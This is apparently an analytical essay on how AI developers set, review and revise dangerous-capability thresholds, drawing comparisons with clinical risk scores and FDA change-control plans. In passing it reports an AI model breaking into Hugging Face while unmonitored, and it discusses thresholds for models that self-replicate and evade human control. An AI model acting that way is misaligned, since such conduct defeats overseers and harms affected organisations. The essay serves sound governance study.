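Testers can find the equivalent cut-off on a new test by running older models on both the old and new tests. If models that scored 40%, 50% and 60% on the old test score 8%, 12% and 20% on the new one, an old cut-off of 50% becomes 12%. This doesn't work once models score near the maximum on the old test, so developers should introduce the new test before then. The two tests may also rank models differently, in which case no single cut-off will flag exactly the same models.

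A developer has to **rewrite the threshold** itself when even a perfect test would measure the wrong thing. For example, a threshold based on zero-day exploits misses low-skilled crime. Lowering the test's cut-off wouldn't help, because that danger doesn't come from exploits.

**Adding a category** most resembles the guideline's addition of 30-year risk, which included people the ten-year cut-offs were never meant to find. For example, a threshold defined by how much a model helps human attackers would not count the break-in at Hugging Face, since no human attacker was using the model. Whether to add a category is partly a question of policy rather than evidence.

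### Scarce data against a changing technology

The lung-transplant study strongly supports small corrections. Sixty deaths a quarter were enough to estimate one or two numbers but not 15, and AI developers have even less data, with no catastrophes and only a handful of comparable models. A developer that rewrites its thresholds after every incident may fit them to the details of the latest one, much as the refitted model reflected the luck of a few patients. Small corrections also keep old and new results comparable, and they are faster than rebuilding. PREVENT appeared in 2023, but the cholesterol guideline that settled its cut-offs did not follow until 2026. An AI developer would have replaced its models several times in that period.

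Recalibrating a threshold works only if the test still ranks models by how dangerous they are. Shifting EuroSCORE's intercept was reasonable because the score kept ranking patients well for a decade. But suppose model A scores 70% on a test of hacking questions and model B scores 50%, yet B works well as an agent and can complete whole attacks, which A can't. Any cut-off low enough to flag B also flags A. The step from chatbots to agents, which made RAND's cyber trial out of date within months, may have caused this kind of failure.

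The shortage of data is also less of an obstacle to rebuilding an AI threshold than to refitting a patient score. Estimating 15 coefficients takes hundreds of events, but a single clear counterexample can refute an assumption such as "novices can't carry out this attack". The counterexample can't show where the new cut-off should go, so a developer may have good reason to discard a threshold long before it has the evidence to set a precise replacement.

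The closed testing procedure keeps the old score unless the data show that it needs changing. That default is sensible when an unnecessary update would make a working score less accurate, but it is a poor one for a dangerous AI capability, where wrongly keeping an old threshold could leave a model without the safeguards it needs. A better rule would require less evidence for a temporary tightening than for a permanent change. A developer with early signs that a threshold triggers too late could lower the test's cut-off at once, then run the trials needed to decide whether to keep the lower cut-off or rewrite the threshold. This would cause some false alarms in the meantime.

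Lowering the cut-off wouldn't work for models A and B, because a cut-off low enough to include B would also restrict A for no benefit. Until the developer has a test that ranks the two correctly, it would do better to apply the stricter safeguards to any model that can run as an agent.

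## How often should thresholds be reviewed?

Developers can review thresholds and change them on different timetables. A review compares the threshold with new evidence and requires little beyond staff time if nothing is wrong. Changing a threshold can do damage, as refitting a model every quarter did in the lung-transplant study.

### Schedules in medicine

The developers of QRISK, the British heart-risk score, update it every year. The American College of Surgeons updates its surgical risk calculator twice a year. The US lung allocation score, which sets patients' priority for a transplant, was updated twice in ten years. Heart surgeons waited about 13 years for EuroSCORE II. Jenkins and colleagues observe that the timing of updates is often arbitrary and depends on funding, so a score may mislead doctors for years before anyone checks it.

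A recently updated score can also be out of date. Suppose a disease becomes steadily more common over five years, and statisticians fit a score to all five years of data. Jenkins and colleagues point out that its estimates will suit the middle of that period, so they will be about two and a half years out of date when the score is released. Updating the score every year on the latest five years of data would keep the lag from growing but wouldn't remove it.

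### Updating a score that has not drifted

Unneeded updates can worsen a model's calibration. In a simulation, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared a fixed model with models updated once or every quarter. When the event rate stayed at 5% a year, updating made calibration slightly worse because each update picked up chance variation in the newest data. When the rate rose to 8% or fell to 2%, the fixed model's overall level of predicted risk drifted further from the true level each quarter. Quarterly updates kept it close to correct more consistently than a single update did.

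In the same study, researchers also updated a model of Covid-19 deaths in Britain on a regular schedule, and this made its predictions worse. They adjusted the model's level to match deaths between August and October 2020, when there were few, and tested it on the following winter's wave. The calibration intercept was 3.16, meaning there were roughly 24 times as many deaths as predicted. The original first-wave model, without any update, was too low by a factor of about 1.8. When updates come less often than conditions change, a score can be left fitted to conditions that have just ended.

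An alternative is to check often but update only when the error is large. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* did this with its moving window of 2,000 Covid-19 patients. The system checked the model after every 500 new patients and updated it if predicted and actual survival differed by more than three percentage points on average. Over 25,677 patients, one of the models had an average error of 11.6 percentage points without updates and 1.5 with this rule. A version that updated at every step had an average error of 2.4 points, but it also used a different updating method, so the comparison doesn't prove that waiting for a large error was better.

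The researchers tuned the window and the limit to their own data, so another hospital might need different ones. AI developers rarely have 2,000 outcomes to put in a window, but they can still separate the decision to check a threshold from the decision to change it. They can fix the dates of the checks and state beforehand how large a discrepancy would make them change the threshold.

### The intervals now in force

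AI companies and governments have mostly settled on reviewing a whole framework every year and reporting on particular models or risks more often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has the shortest cycle among the three companies. Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Framework or law | What the developer does | Longest interval |
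|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Publishes a risk report | 6 months |
| OpenAI | Reviews its framework | 1 year |
| Google DeepMind | Reviews its framework | 1 year |
| EU Code of Practice | Assesses its framework | 1 year |
| EU Code of Practice | Updates its report on its most capable models | 6 months, with exceptions |
| California (SB 53) | Reviews its framework | 1 year |
| California (SB 53) | Sends the state a summary of risks from internal use | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule |
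| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Reviews its framework | 1 year |
| Illinois (SB 315) | Undergoes an independent audit, from 2028 | 1 year |

A risk report compares current models with the existing thresholds, so it can show that a model has crossed one. A framework review checks whether the thresholds are still in the right place. Only the framework review would correct a threshold that triggers too late, and of the two duties, it is usually the yearly one.

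A review also needn't lead to a change: OpenAI's Critical wording was 16 months old when the company applied it to Astra.

Even Anthropic's reports can be up to 30 days out of date when published, because each one covers the company's models as of an earlier date. If the next report follows six months later, readers may by then be relying on information that is seven months old. Anthropic adopted the 30-day allowance in July so that its staff could write more thorough reports without having to add last-minute developments.

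### Triggers based on computing power

Anthropic used to time its tests partly by increases in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required a comprehensive assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last model to receive one. It also required one after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation, even if the model itself was the same.

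The compute trigger's advantage over any fixed date is that it comes sooner when progress speeds up. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a fourfold increase takes about 7.6 months, so the six-month limit would come first. If the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold growth a year, the fourfold increase would take only 3.8 months and trigger the assessment before the six-month limit.

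But effective compute doesn't include improvements made after training, such as better tools and prompts. Anthropic had no good way to measure those, so it used the number of months that had passed instead.

Anthropic's six-month limit between rounds of tests replaced a three-month one. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round three days late. It concluded that the three-month deadline had encouraged rushed work, and that the extra days had allowed better elicitation of the model's capabilities. Some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Testing twice a year instead of four times may therefore be more useful if the extra time allows more careful work.

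The current policy has no numerical compute trigger. Between regular reports, Anthropic publishes an analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

### Events and fixed dates

An event trigger is a named occurrence that starts a review before its scheduled date. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, a large change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, can require a new assessment. Other useful triggers would be a new kind of attack, a sharp fall in the price of a capability, or models scoring near the maximum on an indicator test.

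The workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper produced an argument against updating risk models only on a fixed schedule. Evidence that overturns an assumption can arrive between reviews. RAND's trial of AI-assisted hacking ended in January 2026, and coding agents running models from April could solve all of its challenges. A developer with annual reviews and no event triggers that accepted the trial's results in March could have relied on them until March 2027.

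Yet fixed dates are harder to evade. Anyone can tell whether a report is six months old, but the developer usually decides whether a new model is "significantly" more capable, and it has a commercial reason to decide that the model isn't. A developer could also improve its models in small steps, each too small to count as significant. Six successive improvements of 30% compound to nearly a fivefold increase. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy guarded against this by comparing each model with the last one that was comprehensively assessed, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

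Anthropic could tell that it had breached its policy by exactly three days only because the policy set a date. It then doubled the interval, partly because the deadline had put pressure on the quality of the work.

Event triggers also depend on someone noticing the event. A hospital knows when it extends a score to new patients, but criminals may find a better way to use a model without its developer finding out. It therefore makes sense to use both scheduled reviews and event triggers, and to act on whichever comes first. The EU Code does this for framework assessments, which are due every 12 months or as soon as a company has reason to think its framework is materially inadequate.

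### What delay costs

If a capability doubles at a steady rate, its growth during a delay is:

growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a review takes one month, testing then takes three, and building safeguards takes another six. If the capability doubles every four months, it grows 5.7-fold in those ten months. If it doubles every two months, it grows 32-fold. If a model could handle one-hour tasks when it crossed the threshold, its successors would handle tasks of nearly six hours in the first case, or 32 hours in the second, by the time the safeguards are ready.

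This assumes that the review starts on the day a model crosses the threshold. With a fixed schedule, the average wait for the next review is half the interval.

| Review schedule | Average total delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate event trigger | 10 months | 5.7-fold | 32-fold |
| Every 3 months | 11.5 months | 7.3-fold | 54-fold |
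| Every 6 months | 13 months | 9.5-fold | 91-fold |
| Every year | 16 months | 16-fold | 256-fold |

Moving from yearly to quarterly reviews shortens the average delay in putting safeguards in place by 4.5 months. That is a large gain, but building the safeguards in advance would save six months. A developer that starts building them only when they are needed will go without them for that long, even if it detects the need immediately.

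The four-month figure is close to METR's January re-estimate of task lengths, which put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months. At that rate, capability would grow about fivefold in ten months. The rate may have changed since then. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models were still advancing quickly at work relevant to AI research, and that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

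Benchmark tasks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations from benchmarks put the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time at 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. At OpenAI, the actual length also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

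How much this matters depends on the danger. Real research is messy, and it is often unclear whether a piece of work has succeeded. An attacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works, so benchmark trends may be a fair guide for hacking. For capabilities that depend on judgement or laboratory skill, the growth figures in the table are probably too high. Also, if task length increases fivefold, expected harm could rise by more than that or by less.

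### Warning levels below the threshold

Developers can respond to delay by starting work before a model reaches the threshold, as Google does with its alert thresholds. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below its Critical Capability Levels and let it start monitoring a danger earlier.

The delay formula also shows how low a warning level should be:

warning level = threshold ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

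Suppose the threshold is the ability to complete a 40-hour attack, and the developer needs ten months to prepare. If the length of attack that models can complete doubles every four months, the developer should set the warning level at attacks of about seven hours, or at an hour and a quarter if it doubles every two months.

The warning level is therefore only as reliable as the forecast behind it. If the developer sets it at seven hours and capability then doubles every two months, models will reach the threshold in five months rather than ten, and the developer will have models at or above the threshold for five months before its safeguards are finished.

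Anthropic has found it hard to choose the gap. In its first policy, from 2023, it set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it had tested and the threshold. Models would cross that buffer in about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, and in about five months if it grew 81-fold. Anthropic dropped the number in 2024 because its staff couldn't predict with confidence how large the buffer had to be.

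It also used a warning level defined by capability. Version 2.2 treated the ability to do a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours as a checkpoint on the way to automated AI research. Once a model reached this checkpoint, Anthropic would begin testing for the full threshold. It aimed to have stronger security in place, or nearly in place, by then.

Low warning levels produce more false alarms, because some models will reach the warning level long before the threshold. These false alarms do little harm if a warning only starts tests and engineering work.

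### Acting on a forecast

The other response is to let a forecast trigger the threshold itself. One route to Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research works this way, because an expected doubling of the rate of progress counts as well as an observed one. Version 3.4 adds that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. (The other route is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.)

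Measuring such a doubling is difficult. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside attempt. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores to compare the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

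Other reasonable analyses of the data gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

If the length of tasks that models can complete also grew 1.9 times as fast, it would double about every 2.3 months instead of every 4.3. Over a ten-month delay, it would then grow 21-fold instead of fivefold. The two measures may not speed up by the same factor, so this is only an illustration.

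The plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, so Anthropic can't tell from the measurement whether it has crossed the threshold. If Anthropic waited until the whole range lay above 2, and the range stayed proportionally as wide, the central estimate would have to reach about 2.5 first. A rule that required that much certainty would therefore trigger well after progress had doubled.

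The evidence also arrives late, because researchers have to finish several models before faster research shows up as a faster trend in the scores. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed in its filings to sell shares to the public. On 26 October, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress.

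One day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold earlier. Its August risk report put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted version. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models hadn't. If they had, Anthropic's announcement came almost four months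 late, even under a policy that allowed it to act on expectations.

A forecast can trigger a threshold earlier than a measurement can, but forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers.

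Here the forecast led to the stricter conclusion, which makes it more credible. But a developer with the same freedom could as easily forecast that progress was about to slow, and use that to justify a looser conclusion. It could reduce the suspicion that its forecasts are self-serving by registering them with an outside reviewer before the results are known, so that someone can later score them.

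### A baseline that ages

Any threshold based on the rate of progress needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can matter as much as the multiple applied to it. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.4 drops those years and requires double the rate that Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.

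The newer wording is harder to meet if progress sped up for other reasons, and there is evidence that it did. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong signs of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures. Separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for older kinds of model fitted those three measures best. The reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the older kinds. Measured against the older trend, they would have met a simple doubling rule even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

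A proposed alternative sets the trigger at five times the baseline rate, sustained for three months. The three-month wait would help filter out sudden jumps like the one Epoch AI found, but it would also allow the equivalent of 15 months of normal progress before the rule triggered. If capability normally doubles every four months, it would double every 24 days at the faster rate and grow about 13-fold during the wait. Another ten months at that pace would multiply it by nearly 5,800. That number is not a forecast, but under this rule the safeguards would have to be ready before the trigger.

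The strictness of the fivefold rule depends on the baseline. Reasoning models already progress at two to three times the rate of the older trend, so if that trend is the baseline, a further speed-up of 1.7 to 2.5 times would meet the rule. If the baseline is the reasoning models' trend, the rule requires progress at 10 to 15 times the older rate.

Updating the baseline every year, however, could hide accelerating progress. If the rate of progress doubled each year, it would pass five times the original rate in the third year. But it would always be exactly double the previous year's rate, so a rule that used that rate as its baseline would never trigger, however fast progress became. Measuring uplift against the latest public tools has the same flaw.

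A fixed baseline is therefore safer, as long as the developer also compares the rate with the most recent year's, so that readers can tell a new acceleration from an old one. To keep the baseline fixed when they replace a saturated benchmark, testers have to remeasure the old rate on the new benchmark, using old models that may no longer be available.

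## Who may change a threshold, and how can outsiders tell correction from loosening?

Suppose a developer raises the cut-off on a hacking test from 50% to 70%. It may have found that models scoring 60% fail at realistic attacks, so the old cut-off was too low. Or it may have a model that scores 60% and want to release it without stricter safeguards. The edit is identical either way, and the developer gets to release sooner and with fewer restrictions.

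Outsiders have no vote on changes to a threshold. Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

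### OpenAI's rewrites

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the April 2025 rewrite, under which OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved persuasion, which the 2023 version tracked, to other company policies, such as restrictions on political campaigning. It made nuclear and radiological weapons a research category, meaning it studies the danger but has no threshold for it.

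If a danger must be measurable to get a threshold, a severe danger can go without one because nobody has worked out how to test for it. OpenAI says it is developing tests for its research categories.

The rewrite also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the rival's. Google added a provision about rivals' models to its framework in 2025, and Anthropic did so in 2026. Because each company's precautions now depend partly on its competitors, one careless release can lead all three to loosen theirs.

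OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with the rewrite. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the list with the old and new texts and found it incomplete. The list left out that OpenAI had dropped its promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, and that outside testing was now at the company's discretion. It also omitted a new footnote under which models made by fine-tuning or compressing a model below the High threshold would ordinarily need no extra safety measures. The footnote matters for calibration because fine-tuning can bring out abilities that the original model's tests missed.

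The next rewrite followed the break-in at Hugging Face. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra might be Critical as the reasons for its new precautions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on the model that broke in, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then made monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

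OpenAI tightened its practice first and left the framework's text for later. Six weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards from training to release. Tightening first was right in an emergency, but until OpenAI writes such practices into a framework, it can drop them without revising anything.

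### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by the research organisation GovAI. GovAI also notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that loosens its policy may therefore also change what lawmakers regard as normal.

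People can reasonably disagree about whether the first revision, in October 2024, loosened this rule. It allowed Anthropic to use interim measures and "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if the full safeguards weren't ready. Zhu counts this as a weakening that Anthropic's account never identified, and the account did describe the company as "maintaining our commitment". Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full safeguards. Version 2.2 also still required Anthropic to pause some training.

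The same revision changed a threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive without human help. Reaching it had automatically triggered stricter safeguards, but after the revision it triggered only more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it no longer believed the level of ability it had originally chosen called for the stricter safeguards.

In May 2025, Anthropic changed its stricter security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main biological danger came from many people getting around a model's restrictions, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be correct, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic put it into force.

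Version 3.0, in February 2026, went much further. It removed the commitment to pause regardless of what rivals do, and it separated Anthropic's own plans from its advice to the industry. Anthropic cited the "zone of ambiguity" in its test results and argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier.

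Anthropic has kept part of its old commitment. It will delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have one can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If some competitors are close to having such a model and are careless about the risk, Anthropic does not promise to delay, although it says it would strongly consider doing so.

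Critics can point to Anthropic's concession that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". They can add that a promise to stop is most valuable when rivals are racing, which is when the new version doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Anthropic can reply that a promise it would have to break is worth little, and that version 3.0 introduced public risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. Both arguments have force, but the critics' argument is about what Anthropic should tolerate and Anthropic's is about what it can achieve, so neither settles whether the old thresholds were set at the wrong level.

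The separation had practical consequences in November, when, according to Zinner, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research. The company's own plan for that threshold calls for ambitious security research, comprehensive records of AI development, alignment tests and externally reviewed reports. Its much more demanding recommendation for the industry, which it hasn't promised to meet alone, calls for a strong argument that even users backed by the most capable states won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

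### The missing cyber category

Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to keeping a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no settled threshold. Cyber operations were on it. Version 3.0 dropped the list, and Zhu found no mention of the removal in Anthropic's account of the revision.

The cyber category hasn't returned. The table of thresholds in version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as its newest on 2 December 2026, covers two levels of biological and chemical weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. In April, within about two months of dropping the list, the company limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Anthropic evidently still treats hacking as dangerous, but its policy no longer includes a cyber threshold that outsiders can check its decisions against.

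Most of the later revisions were small. Version 3.1 confirmed that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it, and version 3.2 gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can't tell from that phrase whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach.

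Version 3.4 settled whether the automated research threshold is met when AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its normal rate without AI, and AI tools doubled it back to normal. Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, despite AI's large contribution. It argues that the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration, whereas progress may continue at the same rate if other forces keep slowing it by as much as AI speeds it up.

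### Estimate, cut-off or tolerance

Few of these changes fit neatly into one of the three kinds of revision: a new estimate of risk, a new cut-off, or a new tolerance for harm.

| Change | Developer's reason | Best classification |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (2025) | Other policies will cover it | New tolerance, since a threshold no longer limits release |
| OpenAI may relax safeguards after a rival's release (2025) | The danger may have changed | New tolerance, supported by an estimate |
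| Anthropic makes self-replication a checkpoint (2024) | The ability is less dangerous than it thought | New estimate |
| Anthropic excludes insiders (2025) | Insider theft adds little risk | New estimate, though it also accepts some risk |
| Anthropic ends its unconditional pause (2026) | Pausing alone could make the world less safe | New tolerance |
| Anthropic drops the list that included cyber (2026) | None identified | Impossible to classify |
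| Anthropic narrows "accelerated" research (2026) | The threshold should mark runaway progress | New cut-off |

The end of the unconditional pause is the hardest change to classify. Anthropic argues that a pause by one company would raise the total risk, but no available test can check that estimate. The change lets Anthropic run risks with its own models that its earlier policy ruled out. Calling it a correction would suggest that someone had measured the old limit and found it wrong.

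### How much change goes unannounced

Zhu measured how often developers' own accounts identify such changes. Zhu collected the public frameworks of twelve developers and traced 710 commitments, with wording from "we must" to "we may", across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Each commitment was recorded as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, added or moved to another document in the later version.

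Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone reading only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed and in which direction.

Eight of the twelve pairs came with an account. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which the accounts clearly identified 140. For another 134, the accounts named the general subject but not the direction or the substance. Microsoft, for example, wrote that it was "adjusting" how often it discussed improvements to its framework, but not that it had moved from every six months to every twelve. The accounts left out the other 118 changes entirely. In total, 64% of the material changes were not clearly identified, including the 30% that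 were left out. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published no account for any of the remaining four pairs.

| Revision | Material changes | Not clearly identified | Not identified at all | Existing commitments: share of changes that weakened them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI 2023 to 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
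| Google 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |

Long explanations did little to show readers what had changed. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words and still left most changes unclear. A redline, which marks every edit in the text, worked far better. The redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marked all five material changes, while the written summaries did not clearly identify two of them. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

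For triggers and thresholds alone, developers' accounts did not clearly identify 60% of changes, but they left out only 18% entirely. Developers often hint that a threshold has moved without explaining how. For example, Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels when it replaced the figure of twice the 2020–2024 rate in its threshold for AI research with a reference to "historical rates".

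Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers the share to 48%, so loosening does not account for three-quarters of all revisions. Zhu also counted changes that were stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakenings, but excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

In their accounts, developers failed to clearly identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient count, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers seem about equally likely to omit both kinds of change but more likely to describe weakenings vaguely. Zhu draws no conclusion about whether this is deliberate, since staff may simply be more eager to write about what they have added.

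### How far to trust the count

No human coded the changes independently of Zhu. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked 45 of the rest. Three repeat runs by the same model led to a second look at 249 rows, which new copies of the model recoded without access to the earlier answers. The model was also coding the policies of Anthropic and its competitors, which is another reason to want human coders.

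These checks lowered the lenient figure from 53% to 30%, but the strict one only from 67% to 64%. Two other Claude models then recoded a sample of fifty changes and agreed closely with Zhu about whether a commitment had weakened. On whether the developer had announced the change, agreement was about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial.

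Both percentages are therefore less certain than the general conclusion that developers' accounts omit many changes or describe them unclearly. The percentages also depend on how changes are counted. When the count is by document section instead of by commitment, 49% of changes were not clearly identified and 20% were missing from the accounts.

The study can't show how many commitments were wrongly weakened. If the 2023 frameworks were too strict or too detailed, good revisions would weaken many commitments. Judging whether a change was right requires the evidence behind it, which the edit itself doesn't contain.

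### What the law asks for

California and the European Union both require developers to explain revisions. Zhu explains that under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must explain in an attached changelog how and why the framework changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

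Neither rule requires a list of every changed commitment, and a vague explanation may satisfy both. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance document for such laws. Its changelog for March 2026 records that the company revised its risk tiers in four categories "to better align with our evolving threat models and capability assessments". The entry gives a reason but omits whether any tier became stricter. Readers can't find out by comparing versions, because Anthropic had removed the earlier ones from its website by the time Zhu collected the documents.

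The California law took effect in January 2026. Accounts of the three revisions before that date did not clearly identify 60% of material changes, compared with 67% for the five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect, but they offer no sign that it has helped.

A developer can also revise a framework without changing its version label. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced this way. Most of the edits were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta removed the words "match or" from its framework's scope, so it no longer covered models that only equalled the most advanced ones.

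### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many medical devices before sale, and a significant change normally requires a new application. Under that rule, a manufacturer of AI software would have to reapply often. Since 2022, US law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device, so that the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without a new application. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

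A plan has three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for making them, including the data it will use, how it will retrain and test the software, the results the new version must achieve, and how it will release the update. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect one another.

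For example, the manufacturer of a sepsis alert might plan to retrain it each year on recent patients. The plan could require the new version to find at least as many true cases as the old one, with no more false alarms, in every major patient group. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application to the FDA; otherwise the old version stays in use. Using the software to diagnose a different disease would change its intended use, so the manufacturer would have to submit a new application.

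This method is useful for AI thresholds mainly because the developer commits to a test before knowing whether the result will suit it. The method also separates technical updates from changes of purpose. Updating an estimate is like retraining the sepsis alert, while accepting more harm is like giving the device a new use.

The FDA approves the plan and can enforce it, but no regulator has that role for most frontier safety frameworks. Outside approval is also more important for AI, because a developer that revises a threshold is changing the standard by which others judge its product, while the medical manufacturer is changing the product itself.

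### Proposed rules for changing a threshold

The rules below are a proposal that no developer has adopted in full. They require more for relaxing a threshold than for tightening one.

| Change | What the developer must show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten temporarily | A plausible reason for concern | The responsible officer, at once |
| Tighten permanently | Evidence that the old threshold triggers too late | The board |
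| Relax because the estimate was too high | A test that could have revealed the danger, with strong elicitation | The board, after an outside review |
| Relax because the cut-off was too low | Results for the same models under the old and new rules | The board, after an outside review |
| Accept more harm | How much more, who bears it, and why | The board, after public notice and an outside review |

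A developer should be able to end a temporary tightening without meeting the full standard for relaxation, provided the threshold ends up no looser than it was before. Otherwise precautions would be hard to reverse, and developers would hesitate to take them. To prevent the tightening from being ended early for convenience, the developer should state at the start what evidence would justify ending it.

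Each revision would come with a list of every material change. The list would give the old and new wording, whether the change tightens or loosens the threshold, and whether the developer is changing an estimate, a cut-off or its tolerance for harm. Zhu recommends a similar list without the last item. Including that item would force a developer to admit when it has no new evidence. Replacing a number with a phrase such as "historical rates" would count as loosening unless the developer showed otherwise.

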